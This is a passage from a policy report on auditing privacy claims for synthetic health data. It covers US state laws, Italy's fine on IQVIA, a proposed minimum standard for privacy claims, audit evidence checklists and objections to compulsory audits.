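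Utah requires less. According to Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung, its 2024 law treats synthetic data without direct identifiers as non-personal without further justification, so the people in the original records have no right to see, correct or delete the synthetic data. On that reading, the law would not cover a synthetic table containing an exact copy of patient 8's record from the clinic, because the row has no name in it.

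California excludes de-identified data from its privacy law only if nobody can reasonably use them to infer information about a particular consumer. The holder must also promise publicly not to re-identify anyone and bind every recipient by contract. These conditions are stricter than Utah's, but a producer could still meet them without attacking its own data.

### Italy's fine on IQVIA

In September 2026 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined IQVIA Solutions Italy €7 million over a health database that the company called anonymous. The database contained real patients' records with codes in place of names, not synthetic data, but the case is relevant here because the Garante rejected IQVIA's evidence that the risk was low.

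The database covered about one million patients of 800 family doctors, according to the EDPB's summary of the decision, *Italian DPA fines IQVIA EUR 7 000 000 for unlawful processing* (2026). Each patient's code stayed the same over time and linked their year of birth, sex and location to their diagnoses, symptoms, prescriptions and vaccinations. The Garante concluded that someone could single patients out and potentially re-identify them by reasonably available means. The database also directly identified about 3,370 patients and included health data for about 3,080 of them.

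IQVIA had paid for an add-on that copied the records out of the doctors' software, and the doctors received the software free in return, as Rijo (2026) describes in *Italy fines IQVIA €7M over health data of 1M patients*. Doctors had typed names, tax codes and addresses into free-text fields. The add-on did not remove them and IQVIA had not checked what it extracted, according to Hennis (2026), in *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?*

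Two assessments had rated the risk of re-identification as low. One used k-anonymity, which requires at least k people to share each combination of selected details. The Garante objected that it covers only some of the columns. A hundred women in one town may share a year of birth, while only one has a particular sequence of prescriptions. An auditor who tests synthetic data only on columns where people look alike makes the same mistake.

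IQVIA had commissioned both assessments from a company in its own group. The Garante took this, IQVIA's payments for the software and its use of the data for its own business as signs that IQVIA controlled the database. IQVIA had presented itself as a technological and financial partner in a project led by the doctors' professional society. It also relied on *EDPS v SRB*, under which coded data might not count as personal for a recipient who cannot identify anyone. According to Hennis, the Garante replied that a company that designs the whole flow of data is not a mere recipient. The same reasoning could apply to a vendor that installs its generator in a hospital and uses the output for its own products.

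The case is only an indirect precedent for synthetic data. The Garante also found that IQVIA had no proper legal basis, had not informed patients adequately, had set no suitable retention periods and had not done a data protection impact assessment, the risk study that the GDPR requires before high-risk uses of personal data. The fine was not for omitting an attack test. To continue, IQVIA must comply within 120 days, or the doctors must anonymise the records themselves. IQVIA has reserved the right to appeal, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *La replica di Iqvia* (2026).

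In a separate case, France's regulator had fined a different IQVIA subsidiary €5 million in May over safeguards in its health data warehouses, as CNIL's *Health data* (2026) reports.

### A minimum standard for privacy claims

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung propose a rule for research papers that regulators could adapt. Authors would first state whether they use synthetic data only to reduce exposure or as evidence that people's privacy is safe. Authors who make the second claim would have to meet the Minimum Privacy Claim Standard, which has three conditions:

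1. **Threat model:** describe the attacker and the inference that the protection is meant to limit.
2. **Scope:** state which risks the claim covers and which remain.
3. **Evidence:** provide at least one of a differential privacy guarantee with its epsilon, an audit using inference attacks, or risk results for separate groups of people.

The hospital could meet the standard in a few sentences. It would name the insurer and the employer in its threat model and list what each knows. The scope would be one synthetic table, excluding later tables and discharge summaries. The hospital could give its epsilon of 1 and the attack results as evidence.

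A producer with much weaker protection could also meet the standard. An epsilon of 50 would satisfy the third condition, as would a single distance attack on randomly chosen people. The standard lets readers see how little evidence supports such a claim, so they can challenge it. That may be enough for researchers, who can criticise each other's papers, but not for a hospital's patients, who are unlikely to read the documentation and cannot rerun the tests. Regulators therefore need to require evidence and specify what counts as adequate.

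A 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, discussed the same problem under the name "privacy washing", the use of privacy technology to make a product look safer than it is. Its organisers, who included De Cristofaro, called for a framework to evaluate privacy technologies. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung recount the seminar report's warning that synthetic data are especially open to this misuse, because a producer can keep claiming privacy while its methods and checks stay hidden.

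Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung want such frameworks to be standardised and independent, with compulsory reporting. Without agreement on which attackers to test against and what counts as success, an auditor can choose a test that the data will pass and still report the result truthfully.

### Evidence to require at each stage

An assessor could start with the following list. Each item addresses a way an audit or a release can go wrong.

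| Stage | Evidence | Failure it would catch |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Script and dated log of the random split, with each person's and family's records kept together | Held-out people influence the generator, so leaks look smaller |
| Preparation | Source of every column's range and list of categories | One person's extreme value shows in the output despite differential privacy |
| Training | Log of every run on real records, with its epsilon | Developers tune the generator outside the privacy guarantee |
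| Training | Privacy tests of the exact software version | Bugs such as those in the public versions of PATE-GAN |
| Generation | List of filters and scores that use real records | Missing rows or exact scores reveal who is in the data |
| Testing | Members and non-members flagged by each attack, with separate counts for unusual people | An average close to chance hides a few people whom an attacker can identify |
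| Testing | Attribute attacks on members and comparable non-members | The auditor mistakes a general pattern for a leak, or the reverse |
| Testing text | Searches by meaning as well as by name | A rewritten text without names still reveals whose text it was |
| Testing | Results on a release known to leak and on shuffled labels | A broken test makes a leaky release look safe |
| Release | Checksum of the tested file and a statement about retraining | The public receives data from a generator that nobody tested |
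| Later use | Attacks on all published tables together | Small leaks add up over several releases |

European regulators could ask for this evidence in the impact assessment that a hospital will usually need already if it makes synthetic data from thousands of patients' records. The hospital could attach its attack plan and limits before training and add the results before release. The PDPC likewise recommends recording the acceptance criteria in a company's risk or impact assessment.

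The random split deserves priority because the hospital cannot recreate it later. An auditor can still run an omitted attack or trace the source of a column range next year, but once the generator has trained on every record, none of the hospital's records can serve as non-members in an attack test. A regulator that wanted to start with one binding rule could require anyone training a generator on sensitive data to hold out a random sample of records.

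### Who should audit and what they need to see

The producer's own staff should run the first tests, since they know the data and can fix faults easily. But they also have reasons to stop looking for problems once the results are good. Financial ties can also affect outside assessors, whether they belong to the same group of companies, as in the IQVIA case, or sold the generator. An independent auditor should be able to choose the attacks, report failures and receive the same fee whatever the result.

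Expertise is a separate requirement. A regulator could apply HIPAA's expert determination method to synthetic data and bar the expert from having financial ties to the data's producer or vendor.

Auditing itself creates a privacy risk. To check whether the attacks worked, someone has to know which patients were in the training data, and many tests also need the patients' real records. An outside auditor should therefore work under contract inside the hospital's secure environment and take away only approved results. To check a differential privacy claim, the auditor also needs the code, and can test much of it on artificial records. If customers can query the generator, the auditor needs at least as much access as they have.

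The hospital and the auditor can also arrange the membership test so that neither has to take the other's word for the result:

1. The hospital fixes the patient list and picks a long secret number. It gives the auditor a checksum of each, which is a short code that would no longer match if the hospital changed the original.
2. The auditor supplies a second number, and the two numbers together determine the random split.
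3. After generating the table, the hospital tells the auditor which patients in a tuning group were members. The auditor uses them to set the attacks' thresholds, then names the suspected members in a separate test group.
4. The hospital reveals its secret number. The auditor repeats the split and counts the correct and false accusations.

Neither side can rig the split or change its answers afterwards. The hospital could still cheat by secretly training on the non-members too, which would make the two groups look alike. To rule that out, the auditor has to rerun the training from the logged settings and check that it produces the same table.

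Contracts must allow auditors to test whether people can be re-identified. Many data holders forbid recipients to attempt re-identification, and a blanket ban would also stop honest testers. According to Rijo, California's law makes an exception for a business that tests whether its de-identification works. Agreements for synthetic data could make the same exception for named auditors.

### Matching the demands to the release

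The privacy risk of a synthetic table depends on who can get the data and what a successful attack would reveal. Audit requirements should rise with that risk, because fully auditing every table would waste effort.

| Release | Minimum requirement |
|---|---|
| Software test data made without real records | Proof that the ranges and categories came from outside the data |
| Ordinary business data for the producer's own staff | A search for copies, plus quick membership and attribute attacks |
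| Health data for approved researchers | The same attacks, shadow models for unusual patients, and review by a team that did not build the generator |
| Health data that anyone can download | All the relevant evidence in the list above, an outside auditor, and either differential privacy or an explanation of why the producer did not use it |
| A generator of health data that customers can query | The same as for a public download, with tests on many tables and on every score that customers can see |

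These levels are a proposal, but they are broadly in line with Singapore's advice. The PDPC tells producers that they may have to put protection ahead of usefulness when they publish data openly, and that they should review the risk periodically afterwards. GovTech Singapore adds that an attack may succeed only because the tester gave the attacker unrealistic access or computing power. Such a result should count for less when only a few approved researchers can see the table.

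Using data from only 20 per cent of a population does not justify skipping the test, though some producers may hope that sampling will move them down a level. The PDPC notes that an attacker has a harder time judging membership at 20 per cent coverage than at 90 per cent, but sampling helps less against a precise attack. If an attack correctly flags 2 per cent of members and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of non-members, 83 per cent of the people it flags are members at 20 per cent coverage, compared with 99 per cent at 90 per cent coverage.

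### What an audit can publish

Publishing nothing would protect the audit's details but leave outsiders with only the producer's word. Ganev describes this dilemma for similarity scores. Exact scores can leak real records, but if a vendor hides them, its clients have to trust it blindly and the vendor loses a selling point. An independent auditor is one solution, because clients can then rely on someone who has seen the results and does not sell the product.

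The public report can safely describe the attackers, the scope, the software version and the limits the hospital set in advance. It can include epsilon if the hospital chose it without looking at the data. It can also include rounded success rates for large groups, because readers of a one-off report can't submit guesses for scoring.

Results for very small groups should stay private. Reporting that an attack had identified the only patient with Wilson disease would confirm that this patient was in the training data. The attack's exact threshold should also stay private, because outsiders could use it to calibrate their own attacks.

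### Objections to compulsory audits

Audits are hardest for small organisations. A charity with records of 400 people may have no data scientist, and it needs most of its records for training. If it sets aside 80 people's records and an attack wrongly identifies none of them as training records, the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 3.7 per cent, so even a careful test would establish little. GovTech Singapore warns that small datasets and those with many unique records often look highly vulnerable whatever generator the producer uses. A rule that a large hospital could meet might in practice prevent the charity from publishing anything.

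Free tools such as Synth-MIA and Anonymeter remove part of this objection, but somebody still has to interpret the results. Public bodies could supply that expertise. Singapore runs sandboxes, or trial programmes, for organisations that want to adopt privacy technology. Eleven organisations had put such technology into use there by July 2026, according to GovInsider's *More disclosure, more opportunity?*, so a service for every small producer would have to be far larger. No tool can fix a dataset that contains too few people. The charity could instead pool its records with similar bodies, restrict access or publish a few protected statistics.

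Others defend synthetic data as a practical way to reduce risk, without promising anonymity. A developer who tests payment software on synthetic transactions does not need to put customers' real accounts on a poorly protected test server. One of the PDPC's case studies, from the vendor Betterdata.ai, describes a payment processor in this position. If a thief copied the server, even synthetic data that revealed some real information would usually expose much less than the originals. If a regulator demanded a full audit, the company might go back to using real data.

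Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung accept this use without further justification, provided that nobody presents the data as private. That condition is enough when a company keeps the synthetic data under the same legal protection as the originals, but not when a hospital in the EU publishes a table for anyone to download. The hospital is relying on anonymity even if it never uses the word, because otherwise it would owe its patients the protections of the GDPR. Any exemption should therefore depend on how the producer handles the data, not on how it describes them.

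A lighter rule, requiring only disclosure, would be enough where the producer and the recipients bear the risk themselves, but this is rarely true of personal data. Under such a rule, the producer would state that nobody had tested the data, or that tests had found no copies, and recipients would decide whether to accept the risk. This takes little effort and avoids official-looking certificates that people might trust too much. Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung agree that better disclosure would help, but say it cannot establish which risks the synthetic data reduce, or by how much. Disclosure also gives a choice only to recipients, such as a researcher who downloads the table, and not to a patient whose diagnosis leaks.

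Producers can game fixed thresholds. Ganev kept one harmless synthetic table unchanged, split the real data at random 1,000 times and computed the three common similarity scores for each split. The table passed all three tests for only 380 of the splits, so a producer free to choose the split could turn a failure into a pass. Producers can also try new random seeds, pick weak attacks or design a generator that resists officially listed attacks but leaks in other ways.

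Much of this gaming is preventable. The producer can set the data split, attacks and limits in advance and report every failed attempt, and the auditor can add an attack the producer didn't know about. Regulators can also avoid a single national pass mark and require each producer to justify its limit. That gives producers less of a target but makes decisions harder to predict and compare. Differential privacy is harder to game because its guarantee doesn't depend on which attacks the auditor picks, although someone still has to check the software and judge whether epsilon is small enough.

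The most serious harm from strict tests may be the research they prevent. In another of the PDPC's case studies, Johnson & Johnson reports that researchers were not always satisfied with health data anonymised by older methods, and that synthetic data significantly improved their analysis. If a test blocks such a release, nobody can count the treatments that researchers fail to discover. People with rare diseases could lose the most, because they most need shared data and their records are the hardest to hide.

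Research can continue after a failed audit. The hospital's first table failed, and the second kept the comparisons that researchers needed. Approved researchers could also study more detailed data in a secure environment, though this causes delays and excludes people who cannot get approval. For a very rare disease, the producer may still have to choose between keeping the data useful and protecting the few patients involved. An attack test can show how exposed those patients are, but the producer must still judge whether the research is worth the risk. Regulators should require the producer to explain that judgment alongside the measurements, and to ask the patients for their views where it can.
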